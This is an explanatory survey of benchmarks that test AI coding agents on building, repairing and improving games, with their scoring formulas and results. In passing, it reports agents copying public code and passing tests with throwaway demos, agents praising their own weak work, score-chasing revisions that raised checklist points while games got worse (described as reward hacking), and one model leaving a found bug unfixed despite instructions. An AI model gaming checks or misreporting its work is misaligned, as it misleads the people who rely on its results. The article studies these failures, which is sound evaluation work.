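One task shows how a change can look finished when it isn't. The agent has to rebuild a character's movement code so that the character climbs low steps from any direction but not taller obstacles. The agent can try one example, in which the character approaches a step from one side. In a hidden test, the character approaches from the opposite side, with a tall wall further along. The testing software checks the rules at every game update, so the code fails if the character briefly passes through a wall, even if the character ends up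 in the right place.

In 74.3% of the failed test scenarios, the submitted game ran but broke a rule, and a viewer could easily miss that in a video. Some agents with internet access found the original public project and copied its code, so the published scores come from runs without internet access.

### Building a whole game in the same engine

*GameCraft-Bench* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) uses a real game engine for the demo task. Each of its 140 tasks describes a 2D game, and the agent has to deliver a complete Godot project. The games belong to 15 families, including platformers, strategy games, card games and visual novels.

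The agent also submits recordings of key presses and mouse clicks that demonstrate its game. The testing software starts the game, replays the recordings and films the result. A model judge then looks at two frames per second and scores them against a hidden list of requirements. If the game doesn't start, or the agent supplies no usable recording, the score is zero. Otherwise it is

0.15 × mechanics + 0.35 × content + 0.15 × visual feedback + 0.35 × art

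Here, mechanics covers the basic rules of play, content covers variety and progress through the game, visual feedback covers whether the player can see what is happening, and art covers the overall presentation.

Claude Opus 4.7 did best, with 41.46%. It scored 55.3% on mechanics, 42.8% on visual feedback, 39.5% on content and 36.9% on art. GPT-5.5 came second with 39.49% and a similar pattern. With equal weights, Opus 4.7 would still have scored only about 44%, so the heavy weights on content and art don't explain the low total. Agents could usually make a recognisable game work, but they didn't give it enough levels, variety or polish.

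The 41% on *GameCraft-Bench* is an average quality score, with full marks only for work fit to publish, while the 54% on *GameDevBench* is the share of tasks solved. The two results also come from different models. The gap between them therefore doesn't show that building a game is harder than changing one.

Some low scores had little to do with the games. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 2.15%, largely because it often failed to supply usable recordings. Scores can also be too high, because each agent chooses what the judge sees. Che and colleagues point out that faults outside the submitted recordings can go unnoticed, which is the same problem as when a developer chooses a demo video. The judge was very consistent when it scored the same recordings again, but that doesn't mean its scores were accurate. In a small comparison on three kinds of game, it gave an average score of 26.0, while people gave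 22.7. For idle games, which largely play themselves, it gave 41.7 and people gave 32.9.

Luo and colleagues conclude that looking at screenshots helps agents find faults that they can't see in the code. Their examples are persuasive. In one strategy game, Kimi K2.6 found misplaced units and corrected them. But GPT-5.5 looked at its game only about twice per task and still beat Kimi K2.6, which looked 21 times. The controlled comparison in *GameDevBench* is better evidence for the same conclusion.

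The *GameCraft-Bench* leaderboard covers seven models from the first half of 2026, so it doesn't include the models behind the August demos. *SWE-Game* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5 on similar work in September. Its tasks come from 41 finished Godot games, and it checks most requirements by running the agent's game and reading its internal state. Opus 5 led six models on all five kinds of task, but it scored 50.4 out of 100 when it built a game from a short brief, artwork and a video of the original. No model reached 60, even with a full design document or a partly finished project.

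*SWE-Game* also found such checks more accurate than a judge that watches videos. People had labelled behaviours in 100 generated games as working or broken. Giving working and broken behaviours equal weight, the checks matched those labels 92.6% of the time, and the video judge matched them 78.4%.

### Do good builders make good repairers?

None of these tests measures how well a model's success at building a game predicts its success at changing an existing one. *GameXpert-Bench* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, August 2026) comes closer, because it tests the same 15 models on both tasks. The team is mostly at the Chinese company Tencent.

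In the building part, each model wrote 97 browser games, 44 of them in 3D, starting each game from one prompt and an empty folder. The score combines automated checks of each game's features with people's ratings of how it looked and played.

The repair part starts with 50 confidential, working game levels. The team put 19 to 27 bugs into each level, usually by changing one or two lines per bug. In one version of the task, the prompt lists every fault. In the other, it mentions only matters of appearance or taste and tells the agent to find the rest. A repair counts only if the broken behaviour works again and related behaviour that already worked still does. In one game, the model Hy3 repaired the trigger for a cable car but removed a safeguard from it. It got no credit because a test of whether the player could move forward then failed.

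In the improvement part, the agent receives six requests, one after another, to change aspects of the same existing game, such as its rules, levels, artwork and sound. The changes accumulate, and the team scores the final version. The table shows six of the models. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 also ran the repair part in OpenAI's Codex harness, but the table gives their Claude Code results so the harness is the same for all six.

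| Model | Building | Repair | Drop when most bugs are unlisted | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.7 | 39.0 | 7.6 | 94.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 71.3 | 14.0 | 19.6 | 84.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63.4 | 26.7 | 10.3 | 83.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 63.4 | 13.4 | 20.2 | 73.0 |
| Hy3 | 62.1 | 6.0 | 32.8 | 68.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 59.0 | 16.1 | 10.5 | 74.2 |

The repair score is deliberately harsh. For every whole percentage from 90 to 100, the team calculates the share of tasks where the model fixed at least that percentage of the bugs, then averages the 11 results. A model that fixed 95% of the bugs in every game would score about 55, and one that fixed 85% would score zero. The column therefore exaggerates the differences between models, although their order is still informative.

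Across all 15 models, the rankings for building and repair have a fairly high correlation of about 0.74, but much of it comes from a few models that are good or bad at both tasks. Among the nine models with building scores between 58.0 and 63.4, the correlation is only about 0.37, which could easily be chance with so few models. GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.2 have the same building score, but Sol's repair score is twice as high. Kimi K3 ranks third at building and eighth at repair.

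Some weakening of the correlation is unavoidable in such a narrow group, because small differences in building scores may be noise. Even so, a buyer can treat only a large lead in building games as some evidence that a model is also better at repairing them, since a small lead is almost no evidence.

Building predicts improvement better, with a correlation of about 0.87. This is probably because the improvement requests are mostly for new features that a player can see or hear, such as more maps or a better-looking menu. Like a demo prompt, they specify what to add. With the unlisted bugs, the agent instead has to work out what the game was supposed to do.

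The models' average repair rates were within about 13 points of each other when the prompt listed every bug, and within about 38 points when most were unlisted. Some models stopped looking too early. Others found a bug but left it alone. GLM-5.2, for example, found a group of enemies that no longer worked but didn't fix them, because it considered the repair beyond the "minimal changes" it should make. That caution would often be right in a company's codebase, where odd behaviour may be intentional, but in this test the prompt included an instruction to look for further faults and fix them.

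A visual change can break an existing game. When asked for a new arcade-style design, MiniMax-M3 wrote it but left out a closing tag. The browser then treated the rest of the page as part of the design instructions, so the game never started and the player saw a blank screen.

These tasks still differ a lot from adding shared saves to the mining game. The injected bugs are tiny, real games rarely have 20 of them at once, and none of the projects has players whose saved worlds an agent could destroy. Training on game builds can also raise the building scores. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on records of 55,060 game builds, which raised its score on their own test of building new games from 34.0 to 51.9, but they didn't test whether it got better at repairing existing games.

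## 3D GameDev Arena: large games built over hours

When a prompt is one sentence long, the agent makes up most of the rules, and testers have little to check the finished game against. *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026) tries to make generated games a serious engineering test by specifying them in detail. Its November benchmark has 108 tasks, each with a specification of 2,500 to 5,100 words. The agent starts from an empty folder and has to deliver a complete browser game without human help. Median build times ranged from 2.6 to 7.9 hours across models, and the longest build used 14,407 model calls.

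### What the agents had to build

The tasks cover 14 genres and imitate popular commercial games. One is a kart race modelled on *Crazyracing KartRider*, with two laps and three computer-controlled opponents. Drifting around corners fills a gauge from 0 to 100, and a full gauge earns a booster. The player can store up to two boosters. Pressing Ctrl uses one, but pressing it again during a boost must have no effect. Another task is a duel modelled on *League of Legends*, in which the enemy base has 2,500 hit points and takes no damage while its turret stands.

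These exact rules partly address Hanselman's objection that in one-shot Minecraft clones, much of the specification comes from the famous name, because an agent that builds a typical kart racer will fail wherever the typical rules differ from the written ones. But the original games are still famous, so a model can draw on whatever it has learned about them.

Each agent first wrote a plan, while sub-agents looked for free 3D models and could have AI generate up to five more. It then built the game from the plan, using sub-agents for separate parts, and tested and fixed it until a single command produced the finished page.

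### Fitting the tests to each game

Two agents that build the same kart racer will organise it differently. One may store the number of boosters in a variable called "nitro" and the other in a list called "items", so a test written for one game won't run on the other. *WorldCoder-Bench* avoided this problem by prescribing the names, but many worlds then failed because they reported their state under the wrong names. Bai and colleagues let the agents choose the names and adapt the tests afterwards.

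To keep grading fair, 3D GameDev Arena sets the requirements before any game is built. A separate agent turns the specification into acceptance criteria, each covering several narrower requirements. The team then freezes this rubric so that nobody can drop a requirement because a particular game doesn't meet it.

Once a game is finished, AI agents read its code to find details such as where it stores boosters and which function handles the Ctrl key. They then write several tests for each requirement. Another agent reviews the tests and may revise them once. The tests run on a copy of the game and must not change its rules.

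A test's expected results have to come from the specification, never from the game. Suppose a kart racer should award a booster when the gauge reaches 100, but a bug awards it at 80. A tester who took the number 80 from the code would write a test that the buggy game passes. The test has to check that a gauge at 80 earns nothing.

A requirement counts as met only if the game passes all of its tests. If a game has n valid criteria, and criterion number i covers m_i requirements of which the game meets k_i, then

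functional score = (100 / n) × (k₁/m₁ + k₂/m₂ + … + kₙ/mₙ)

Suppose the kart racer has three criteria and meets 3 of the 4 requirements for drifting, 1 of the 5 for boosters and both requirements for finishing the race. Its score is (100 / 3) × (0.75 + 0.2 + 1) = 65. It meets only 6 of the 11 requirements, or 55%, but the score is higher because every criterion has equal weight, however many requirements it covers. A criterion is left out of the score if the test itself was faulty, but a requirement counts as failed if the test shows that the game can't reach the situation needed to check it.

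When tests are adapted to each game, the same requirement is tested differently in different games, and an AI tester may write easier tests for code that it finds hard to follow. The frozen rubric limits this problem but can't remove it, whereas prescribed names would avoid it.

The agents also see the acceptance criteria while they work, but not the tests. *Building to the Test* (2026) describes agents that had the tests too and passed them by putting the tested behaviour in a throwaway demo, while the library that the user had requested was unused or missing. Bai and colleagues guard against this by having their tests call the functions that the game uses.

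Finally, the functional tests send key presses to a browser with no visible window or call the game's functions directly, then read the resulting values. They don't check any images, so a kart racer whose camera points at the ground could get full marks.

### From votes to a preference score

To find out which games people like, the team runs a public site where visitors compare two games without knowing which agents made them. A vote for a tie or "both bad" counts as half a win for each.

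The team fits the votes with the Bradley–Terry model, the formula behind LMArena's ratings. Here it gives each agent a strength β, and the probability that people prefer a game by agent a to one by agent b is

1 / (1 + e^−(β_a − β_b))

This is the earlier formula with each strength π written as e^β. The published score is an agent's average probability of beating each of the other agents, multiplied by 100.

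The four published scores imply that GPT-6 Astra's strength is about 1.5 higher than Kimi K3's. The formula then gives 1 / (1 + e^−1.5) = 0.82, so people should prefer Astra's game to Kimi K3's about 82% of the time. The same calculation gives Astra a 76% chance against GLM-5.3 and 50% against GPT-6.1 Sol. The three average 69%, which matches Astra's published score of 69.2.

| Model | Harness | Functional score | 3D presentation | Playability | Human preference |
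|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Codex | 64.7 | 57.8 | 68.4 | 69.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 59.4 | 58.5 | 69.5 | 69.2 |
| Kimi K3 | Its own | 59.8 | 42.3 | 64.9 | 25.9 |
| GLM-5.3 | ZCode | 51.2 | 23.5 | 54.9 | 35.8 |

The two middle columns come from a model judge that looks at recordings of important moments in each game. It compares the game's 3D presentation with that of four reference games. For playability, it rates how clearly the game responds to the player's actions and how clear it is what to do next.

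Games made by Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra function equally well, but people strongly prefer Astra's. The AAAWorld benchmark also found weak agreement between checklist results and players' judgments.

Bai and colleagues call their findings preliminary, and they report the preference scores without vote counts or margins of error. The gap between Astra and Kimi K3 is still probably real. Before any modelling, Astra won 66.2% of its comparisons and Kimi K3 won 27.4%, a difference that would be distinguishable from chance even with 100 votes for each model. GLM-5.3 won 30.6%, and distinguishing its small lead over Kimi K3 from chance would take roughly 1,600 votes for each.

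The functional scores aren't directly comparable because each agent completed a different subset of the tasks. Kimi K3's 0.4-point lead over Astra isn't meaningful, and even GPT-6.1 Sol's 5-point lead over Astra could come partly from easier games. For the two middle columns, the team also compared agents on shared tasks only, where Astra leads Kimi K3 by 17.8 points on presentation and 5.2 on playability.

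### How the agents looked for bugs

Bai and colleagues looked for an explanation in the logs, which record every command an agent ran. The table divides the debugging commands into three kinds and also gives the size of the finished program, excluding libraries.

| Model | Median debugging commands per game | Type checks and unit tests | Full builds and project tests | Live browser checks | Median lines of code |
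|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 103 | 8.4% | 83.3% | 8.1% | 2,328 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 55 | 11.2% | 76.8% | 11.4% | 2,885 |
| Kimi K3 | 159.5 | 63.5% | 17.7% | 16.9% | 7,572 |
| GLM-5.3 | 103.5 | 63.4% | 15.2% | 21.1% | 13,824 |

A type check examines code without running it, for instance to find a function that expects a number but receives text. Neither a type check nor a unit test of one component draws the game, so both can pass even if the invisible box that detects collisions sits a metre to the left of the visible kart. The player will then keep crashing when the kart doesn't appear to touch anything.

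Kimi K3 debugged more than any other agent by the median count, but nearly two thirds of its checks were of these two kinds. About 90% of the checks by the two agents in Codex were full builds, tests of the whole project or checks in a live browser. Bai and colleagues conclude that unit tests raise the functional score, while testing the running game makes players like it more. The effect on the functional score makes sense because the functional tests also call the game's functions and read values, much like the unit tests an agent writes for the acceptance criteria.

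The second half fits the numbers less well. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 spent a larger share of their debugging on live browser checks than the Codex agents did. Multiplying these shares by the average number of debugging commands gives roughly 28 live checks per game for Kimi K3 and 25 for GLM-5.3, but about 15 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 14 for Astra. The conclusion therefore depends on the middle column, and a build only assembles the program. Some project tests may have run the whole game, but the published categories don't separate them from the rest.

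Other explanations also fit the logs. The two preferred agents share a developer and a harness, and they wrote much shorter programs. The Codex agents also used mostly simple shapes, and far fewer of them than Kimi K3, which put an average of 13 downloaded 3D models and 60 simple shapes into each game. Downloaded models come with their own scale and orientation, and Bai and colleagues suspect that Kimi K3 often failed to fit them into the scene. Better looks may explain part of the preference, but not all of it, since GLM-5.3's games scored far lower than Kimi K3's on presentation and did no worse in the votes. With only four agents, in two clear groups, nobody can tell which difference between the groups caused the preference.

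### Experiments with a player in the loop

An experiment on smaller browser games gives better evidence that testing a running game helps. In *GUI Agents for Continual Game Generation* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), one agent wrote a game and a second agent played it with mouse and keyboard, without seeing the code. The second agent reported what went wrong, and the first revised the game. A separate model judge then played the finished game and scored it against a checklist that neither agent had seen.

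With GPT-5.4 as both the coding agent and the player, the games met 72.3% of the checklist items. When the researchers removed the player and told the coding agent to reread its own code for mistakes instead, the figure fell to 58.7%. The model, the tasks and the rest of the harness stayed the same, so the player caused the difference.

Jiang and colleagues' OpenGame harness, which builds and runs each game but doesn't play it, scored 55.7% with the same model. The model scored 31.6% when it wrote the whole game in one pass without running it. These comparisons are looser because the methods also differ in other ways, but they suggest that building and running a game helps a lot and that playing it helps further. The full builds in the Codex logs may therefore have improved the games even when the agents didn't play them.

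The judge in this experiment also played the games, so it may have noticed the same kinds of faults as the playing agent. But it agreed with human testers on 87.9% of the items, nearly as often as the humans agreed with each other (91.4%). Human players were more useful to the coding agent than the AI player, especially in later rounds, when the remaining faults were subtle.

An engineer at Anthropic described a similar case in March 2026. The engineer asked Claude Opus 4.5 for a program that lets users design their own 2D games. A single agent produced an editor that looked about right, but the characters in the finished games didn't respond to any key. The characters did move when three agents split the work, with one planning, one building and one testing the program in a live browser. The engineer ran each setup only once, and the three-agent run cost more than 20 times as much. The engineer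 also found that agents tend to praise their own mediocre work. Even the separate testing agent was too lenient at first, and sometimes approved work after finding a real bug in it.

Models differ in how often they run the code they write. *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026) reports tests in which each model wrote a program with a short demo script. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran the script in every trial, GPT-5 in 53% of trials and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 20%. So Kimi K3's debugging habits may come partly from the model, not just its harness.

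### Longer programs and steady goals

Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 wrote roughly three to six times as much code as the Codex agents, in files about twice as long. GLM-5.3 wrote the most code but had the lowest functional score, so more code didn't mean a more complete game. Bai and colleagues suggest that long files make it harder for an agent to track information shared by several parts of the game, so later changes break earlier features. They didn't test this explanation.

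The preferred games are small by professional standards, at 2,300 to 2,900 lines. That is about half the length of the scene Claude Opus 5 made from a paragraph of Tolkien, and the real projects in Che and colleagues' tests averaged about 17,600 lines. The builds took hours because the agents did so much planning, checking and repair. For every agent, the builds that became playable used 20–30% fewer tool calls than the ones that stalled.

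An AI reviewer found that the agents mostly stayed on task over several hours, even though the harness had to shorten the record of earlier work several times. The team divided each run into quarters and sampled up to eight actions from each, and the reviewer judged whether each action still served the task. Averaged over all builds, between 96% and 100% of the sampled actions did, and the figure stayed at 94% or above on the largest tasks.

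Kimi K3's lowest result on those tasks came in the first quarter of the run (84.5%). Across all builds, most of its lapses were failures to follow instructions about how to work, such as starting to code when it was supposed to be planning. GPT-6.1 Sol followed its original plan less closely towards the end of large tasks, but nearly all of the unplanned work still contributed to the game.

This is fairly good evidence that the agents didn't forget what they were building. However, the sample includes only finished builds, and an agent that lost track of the task completely may never have finished. A second AI reviewer agreed with the first in 92.3% of cases, but two reviewers who approve almost everything will agree most of the time anyway. An action can also serve the task and still be a mistake. For example, Kimi K3 worked on the right game for hours and produced one that people didn't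 want to play.

### What the games show about engineering

The benchmark is much better evidence of engineering ability than a posted demo. An agent that meets about 60% of the requirements in a specification of several thousand words has turned many exact rules into a working program, and hidden tests have confirmed it. It worked for hours without a person to correct it. In 86% of the games, the controls scored lower than the menus and instructions. Bai and colleagues think this is because menus resemble ordinary web development, whereas good controls need the camera, input and visual feedback to work together in real time.

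Each model ran in only one harness, so it is less clear how much of this ability belongs to the models. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three harnesses, mostly on repository tasks, and repeated many of the runs. No harness was consistently best. OpenCode's solve rate was 14 points higher than another harness's with one model, but 8 to 9 points lower than both of the others with a different model. Repeating a run changed the result on about 13% of the hardest tasks.

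The model usually matters more than the harness. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) estimates that the range of scores is 5.2 times as wide between models as between harnesses. The harness alone is therefore unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between Astra and Kimi K3, though these studies measured solved tasks, not people's preferences. How a harness shortens the record of earlier work could be especially important in a long build. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) changed how one harness did this and how it responded to stalled work. With very little room for text, the same model then completed 72 of 169 repository tasks, up from 43.

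The agents also had prepared skills, which are folders of instructions, sometimes with scripts and examples, that an agent can open when it needs them. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks with and without such skills. Skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, but the gains varied from 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points across combinations, which reversed some rankings. In the same harness, Gemini 3.5 Flash led GLM 5.1 by 41.1% to 32.7% without skills, but GLM 5.1 led by 58.4% to 48.2% with them.

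One of the skills in *3D GameDev Arena* guides an agent through repeated browser tests of a web game and comes from OpenAI's catalogue for Codex. It may well work best in Codex, the harness that both preferred agents used. To separate the effects of the skills and the harness from those of the model, the team could run GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 in the same harness, with and without the skills, on the same 20 or 30 tasks. Bai and colleagues say their main limitation is the time that evaluation takes, since every game needs its own tests, a recorded play session and human votes.

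No one had to maintain the games either, and the agents never had to work with someone else's code. By contrast, *GameEngineBench* (La, Chang and colleagues, 2026) had agents modify C++ code in a game engine. A 13,800-line racer might be harder to change than a 2,300-line one, or easier if its parts are well separated, but the functional score doesn't show which.

The frozen rubric would make maintainability fairly easy to test. Someone could give every finished kart racer to the same new agent and ask it to add a second track and room for a third booster. Apart from the old limit of two boosters, the original requirements should still hold. If the agent broke twice as many requirements in Kimi K3's games as in Astra's, that would be evidence about maintainability that player votes can't provide.

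## AAAWorld: when a higher automated score means a worse game

In *3D GameDev Arena*, agents whose games performed about equally well in functional tests did very differently with players, but four agents were too few to explain why. *AAAWorld* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared scores from an automated checklist with players' ratings of nearly a thousand games. When an agent in the study used the checklist to improve its own games, their checklist scores went up but players liked them less.

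### How the two scores work

AAAWorld is a late-2026 benchmark of 1,001 tasks, each based on a commercial game from the online store Steam. In each task, an agent must build an original game of a given type in Three.js. The new game may borrow only the core mechanics of the game named in the prompt, and must have its own characters, art and code. The published results come from an open set of 135 tasks. The other 866 form a closed set, which the team keeps off its public leaderboards and rotates between rounds of testing.

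Eight models built games for 30 "Easy" tasks, but to save players' time, only the best four went on to 40 "Medium" tasks and the best two to 50 "Hard" ones. These labels depend on how an early version built by Gemini 3.7 Flash scored on the checklist, so a "Hard" task doesn't necessarily lead to games that disappoint players. The last 15 "Challenge" tasks are for comparing harnesses and kinds of feedback.

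Sixty-three people rated the 979 playable versions without knowing which model or harness had made them. Each rater read a description of the original game, watched a video of it, played the generated version and gave it a score from 0 to 100 in steps of five. A score below 50 means the version is clearly worse than similar games, 50 to 74 means it is a recognisable game with obvious gaps, and 75 or more means it is close to the original within the limits of a browser scene. Removing 342 outliers left 11,794 ratings, with at least ten for each version.

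The human score is called Reference Attainment, or RA. For a model in a given harness, it is

RA = (sum of the average ratings of its games) / (number of tasks)

A game that fails to start properly counts as zero. If a model makes one game that averages 50, another that averages 40, and a third that never loads, its RA is 30.

For the automated score, GPT-6 Astra runs in the Codex harness and opens each game in an automated browser. It first checks six basic conditions, for example that the picture isn't blank and that the player can get into the game. A game that fails any of them scores zero. The rest go through 41 checks worth 100 points. Loading, drawing the scene and getting into play account for 40 points, controls for 20, basic play for 15, rules and feedback for 10, the cycle from start to finish to restart for 8, and stability and speed for 7. Some checks don't apply to every game,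 so the score is

100 × (points earned / points that apply)

A card game without keyboard controls can earn at most 88 points, and if it earns 80 of them, it scores 90.9.

None of the 41 checks tests whether a game is enjoyable or resembles the original. Astra's version of the racing game *Need for Speed Unbound* at first had its left and right steering keys reversed. Two checks test whether the main keys respond and whether they do different things, and a game with reversed steering would pass both.

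### Where the checklist and the players disagree

Across the 979 versions, the correlation between checklist score and RA is only 0.174. It is 0.025 among the 715 versions that scored at least 80 on the checklist, and −0.351 among the 46 that scored at least 95, although the confidence interval for so few versions includes zero.

These correlations are low partly for statistical reasons. The last two come from samples with a narrow range of scores, which usually lowers correlations. Players' ratings are also noisy. Zhou and colleagues estimate the reliability of a game's average rating at 0.727, so even a perfect measure of quality would correlate with the ratings at only about √0.727, or 0.85. Correcting for this raises 0.174 to about 0.20, which is still very low. Noise in the checklist scores could also lower the correlations, but the published reliability figures cover only the players'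 ratings.

The correlation also excludes the 31 games that failed the basic conditions. Including them would raise it, since a game that won't start is clearly bad.

The next table compares GPT-6 Astra with Claude Opus 5.5, the only two models that built games for all 135 tasks. Both ran in the OpenCode harness.

| Tasks | Checklist, Opus 5.5 | Checklist, Astra | RA, Opus 5.5 | RA, Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
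| Easy (30) | 86.75 | 81.95 | 40.94 | 46.61 |
| Medium (40) | 80.63 | 77.16 | 38.99 | 48.21 |
| Hard (50) | 83.68 | 87.61 | 40.37 | 42.71 |
| Challenge (15) | 89.33 | 87.95 | 46.71 | 41.85 |

On the Easy and Medium tasks, Opus 5.5 did better on the checklist, but players preferred Astra's games. Since Astra also ran the checks, a bias towards its own work can't explain this. The result is stronger for the Medium tasks, where Astra's lead was still 6.95 points after the team adjusted for how generous each rater was and used medians instead of averages. On the Easy tasks, the lead fell to 3.02 points, which could be due to chance.

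Astra and Opus 5.5, for example, each built a rooftop brawl based on *Gang Beasts*. Players rated Astra's game higher, but Opus 5.5's game scored higher on the checklist. During the opening countdown, Astra's game showed the whole rooftop, while the camera in Opus 5.5's game sat close to the fighters. A usable camera and good lighting are together worth 2 points on the checklist.

The checklist is much better at ranking models than at ranking individual games. For the eight models on the Easy tasks, the rankings by checklist score and by RA have a correlation of about 0.81, partly because a broken game counts as zero in both. The team later ran three newer models on the Challenge tasks. Claude Fable 5.2 came first among five models on both measures, with 92.73 on the checklist and an RA of 48.07, and the two rankings differed only in the order of second and third place. So the checklist can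 roughly separate strong models from weak ones, but it is unreliable for choosing between two strong models or finding the best of several games.

### What automated judges are good at

The low correlation in AAAWorld doesn't mean that AI agents are bad at checking games, because the players gave an overall opinion of each game instead of answering the questions on the checklist. In the browser-game experiment by Huang and colleagues, human testers answered the same questions as the model judge, such as whether enemies move towards the player. Their scores for whole games had a correlation of 0.89 with the judge's.

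Agreement between automated and human ratings also depends on how fine the distinction is. *WebGameBench* (2026) compared an automated evaluator with human reviewers on 43 browser games. At its highest reasoning setting, the evaluator agreed with the reviewers 85% of the time on whether a game was usable, but only 50% of the time on whether it was excellent, usable or unusable. It rated 12 games as usable that the reviewers considered excellent.

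Automated judges can be too strict as well as too generous. In *OCTAVE*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a model judge browser games from their source code alone. When the model disagreed with human reviewers, it had usually marked a requirement as failed that they considered met. An automated score can therefore help find broken games even if it does not reliably measure how good the working ones are.

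### Four kinds of feedback

A weak correlation is mostly harmless if testers only use the checklist to remove broken games, but it matters more when an agent tries to raise a game's checklist score. Zhou and colleagues tested this on the 15 Challenge tasks with GPT-6 Astra, in both Codex and OpenCode. The agents revised each of the 30 first versions three times under each of four kinds of feedback, producing 360 revised games.

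With fixed prompts, the agent received the same kinds of instruction whatever was wrong with the game. It extended a game mechanic and replaced placeholder art in round two, tested unusual situations in a browser in round three, and polished the result in round four. With checklist feedback, it received the checklist, its score and a report on each check the game fell short on, including the points available, the expected behaviour and what the checking agent saw. With developer feedback, it received short critiques from at least three experienced game developers, such as a note that a level was too simple, and with player feedback, it received the players' average scores and a summary of their comments.

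| Feedback | Checklist, Codex | RA, Codex | Checklist, OpenCode | RA, OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | +1.79 | +0.13 | +2.81 | −0.62 |
| Checklist | +3.49 | −3.72 | +4.45 | −2.97 |
| Developers | +1.51 | +3.88 | +3.51 | +2.55 |
| Players | +3.55 | +5.19 | +2.30 | +4.93 |

The figures are changes from the first version to the fourth. Checklist feedback raised the checklist score but lowered RA in both harnesses. Under Codex, RA fell from 39.73 to 36.01. Fixed prompts hardly changed RA, so three more rounds of work don't normally make a game worse. Player feedback did best with players, and its lead over checklist feedback (8.92 points in Codex and 7.89 in OpenCode) is unlikely to be due to chance.

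The players also graded each game from S (best) to D on stability, playability, visual quality and how well it responded to their actions. Of the 120 grades for the 30 first versions, 88 were B or better and 32 were lower. After checklist feedback, only 60 of the 88 good grades were still B or better, compared with 80 after player feedback and 68 after fixed prompts. Only 7 of the 32 poor grades had risen to B or better, compared with 29 after player feedback and 24 after fixed prompts. Some poor grades would have risen under any of the four kinds of feedback, because a game that was unlucky with its first ratings tends to do better the next time, but only checklist feedback left so many poor grades below B.

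### Task-specific optimisation without training

Unlike a developer that fine-tunes a model for demos, Zhou and colleagues did not retrain GPT-6 Astra. They changed only the text that the agent received, and the agent changed only the game's code. This was still task-specific optimisation. In the terms of *SpecBench* (2026), which studies reward hacking by agents that repeatedly optimise code, the agent improved a public score (the checklist) without improving a private one (the players' opinion).

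The starting scores may explain why this happened. The first versions averaged about 88 points on the checklist, leaving only about 12 to gain, while players gave them about 40 out of 100. Suppose a racing game has dull tracks and vague steering, and also fails a 2-point check for resizing the window. The checklist feedback covers the window but not the tracks. The agent might rewrite the camera code to fix the resizing and, in doing so, make the camera lag behind the car. The score would then rise by about 2 points even though the game had become worse for players.

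Revising a game can make it worse, whatever kind of feedback is used. Developer feedback was the safest, but at least one of the four player grades still dropped in 16–20% of revisions, depending on the harness, compared with 33–47% for checklist feedback. A revision is worth that risk only if the improvement matters to players, and gaining the last few checklist points often doesn't matter to them.

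Pleasing players and scoring well on the checklist don't have to conflict, though. With Codex, player feedback raised the checklist score by 3.55 points, slightly more than checklist feedback did. An agent that tries to please players will also fix many technical faults, but fixing those faults alone may not make players like the game more.

Researchers had already seen the effect with essays. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3.5 revised college application essays five times, using scores and comments from another copy of GPT-3.5. The copy's scores rose well above those of human raters, who thought the essays got worse in the last round. The problem was weaker with GPT-4. Pan and colleagues suspect that the writer and the judge shared blind spots because they were the same model. GPT-6 Astra also had both roles in AAAWorld, so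 shared blind spots could have contributed there too, but the checklist had no questions about enjoyment, and that is probably enough to explain the result.

Automated feedback doesn't always make games worse. *A2Z GameSpec-Bench* (Lee, Jeong et al., 2026) turned long design documents into lists of exact requirements and had GPT-5.6 Sol revise 50 large games. After two rounds, games revised with feedback on those requirements scored 74.3 out of 100, compared with 67.0 for games revised after a general review of the document and the code. In one game, running out of oxygen was supposed to reduce a vessel's hull to 0 immediately. Every version displayed the right screen when the player drowned, but only the version revised with feedback on the requirements changed the hull value.

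The final scores came from the same list of requirements as the feedback, and no players checked whether the games were better, so some of the gain could be the same kind of inflation as in AAAWorld. I think more of it is likely to be real than in AAAWorld, because each list came from the design of that game, and a client who writes a design document wants its requirements met. AAAWorld uses the same 41 checks for a horror game and a football game.

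### How far to trust the players

The choice of raters gave player feedback an advantage unrelated to the quality of the games. Of the 420 final ratings of games revised with player feedback, 159 came from people who had given feedback on an earlier version of the same game. They didn't know which kind of feedback the agent had received, but someone who had complained about the steering would probably notice that it now worked, and might rate the game higher for it than a new player would.

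When Zhou and colleagues excluded these people from the ratings of both groups, player feedback's lead over checklist feedback fell from 8.92 to 3.67 points in Codex and from 7.89 to 5.01 in OpenCode. A separate adjustment for generous and strict raters left a lead of 7.33 points in Codex and 3.95 in OpenCode, and the OpenCode lead was no longer statistically significant. Player feedback still led in every version of the analysis, but its advantage is probably smaller than the main results suggest.

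The harm from checklist feedback may be smaller too. People who had seen their own suggestions carried out in one version might have rated the checklist-guided version harshly by comparison. If so, excluding them would raise the ratings of the checklist-guided games. The corrected figures give only the gap between the two groups, not how much each group's ratings changed, so it is unclear whether RA would still have fallen by 3.72 and 2.97 points.

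Play sessions were also very short. The median rater played for 73 seconds, and three quarters of sessions lasted 103 seconds or less. In that time a player can tell whether the car steers well and the scenery looks good, but not whether the tenth race is still interesting, the difficulty rises sensibly or the game saves progress. The rules of a strategy game may take longer than that to learn.

Ratings from such short sessions probably favour games that make a good first impression. Playability predicted RA better than visual quality did, even when one half of the raters supplied the four grades and the other half supplied the overall score, so the ratings don't simply favour pretty games. But playability after a minute mostly means how the controls feel, which is also a first impression.

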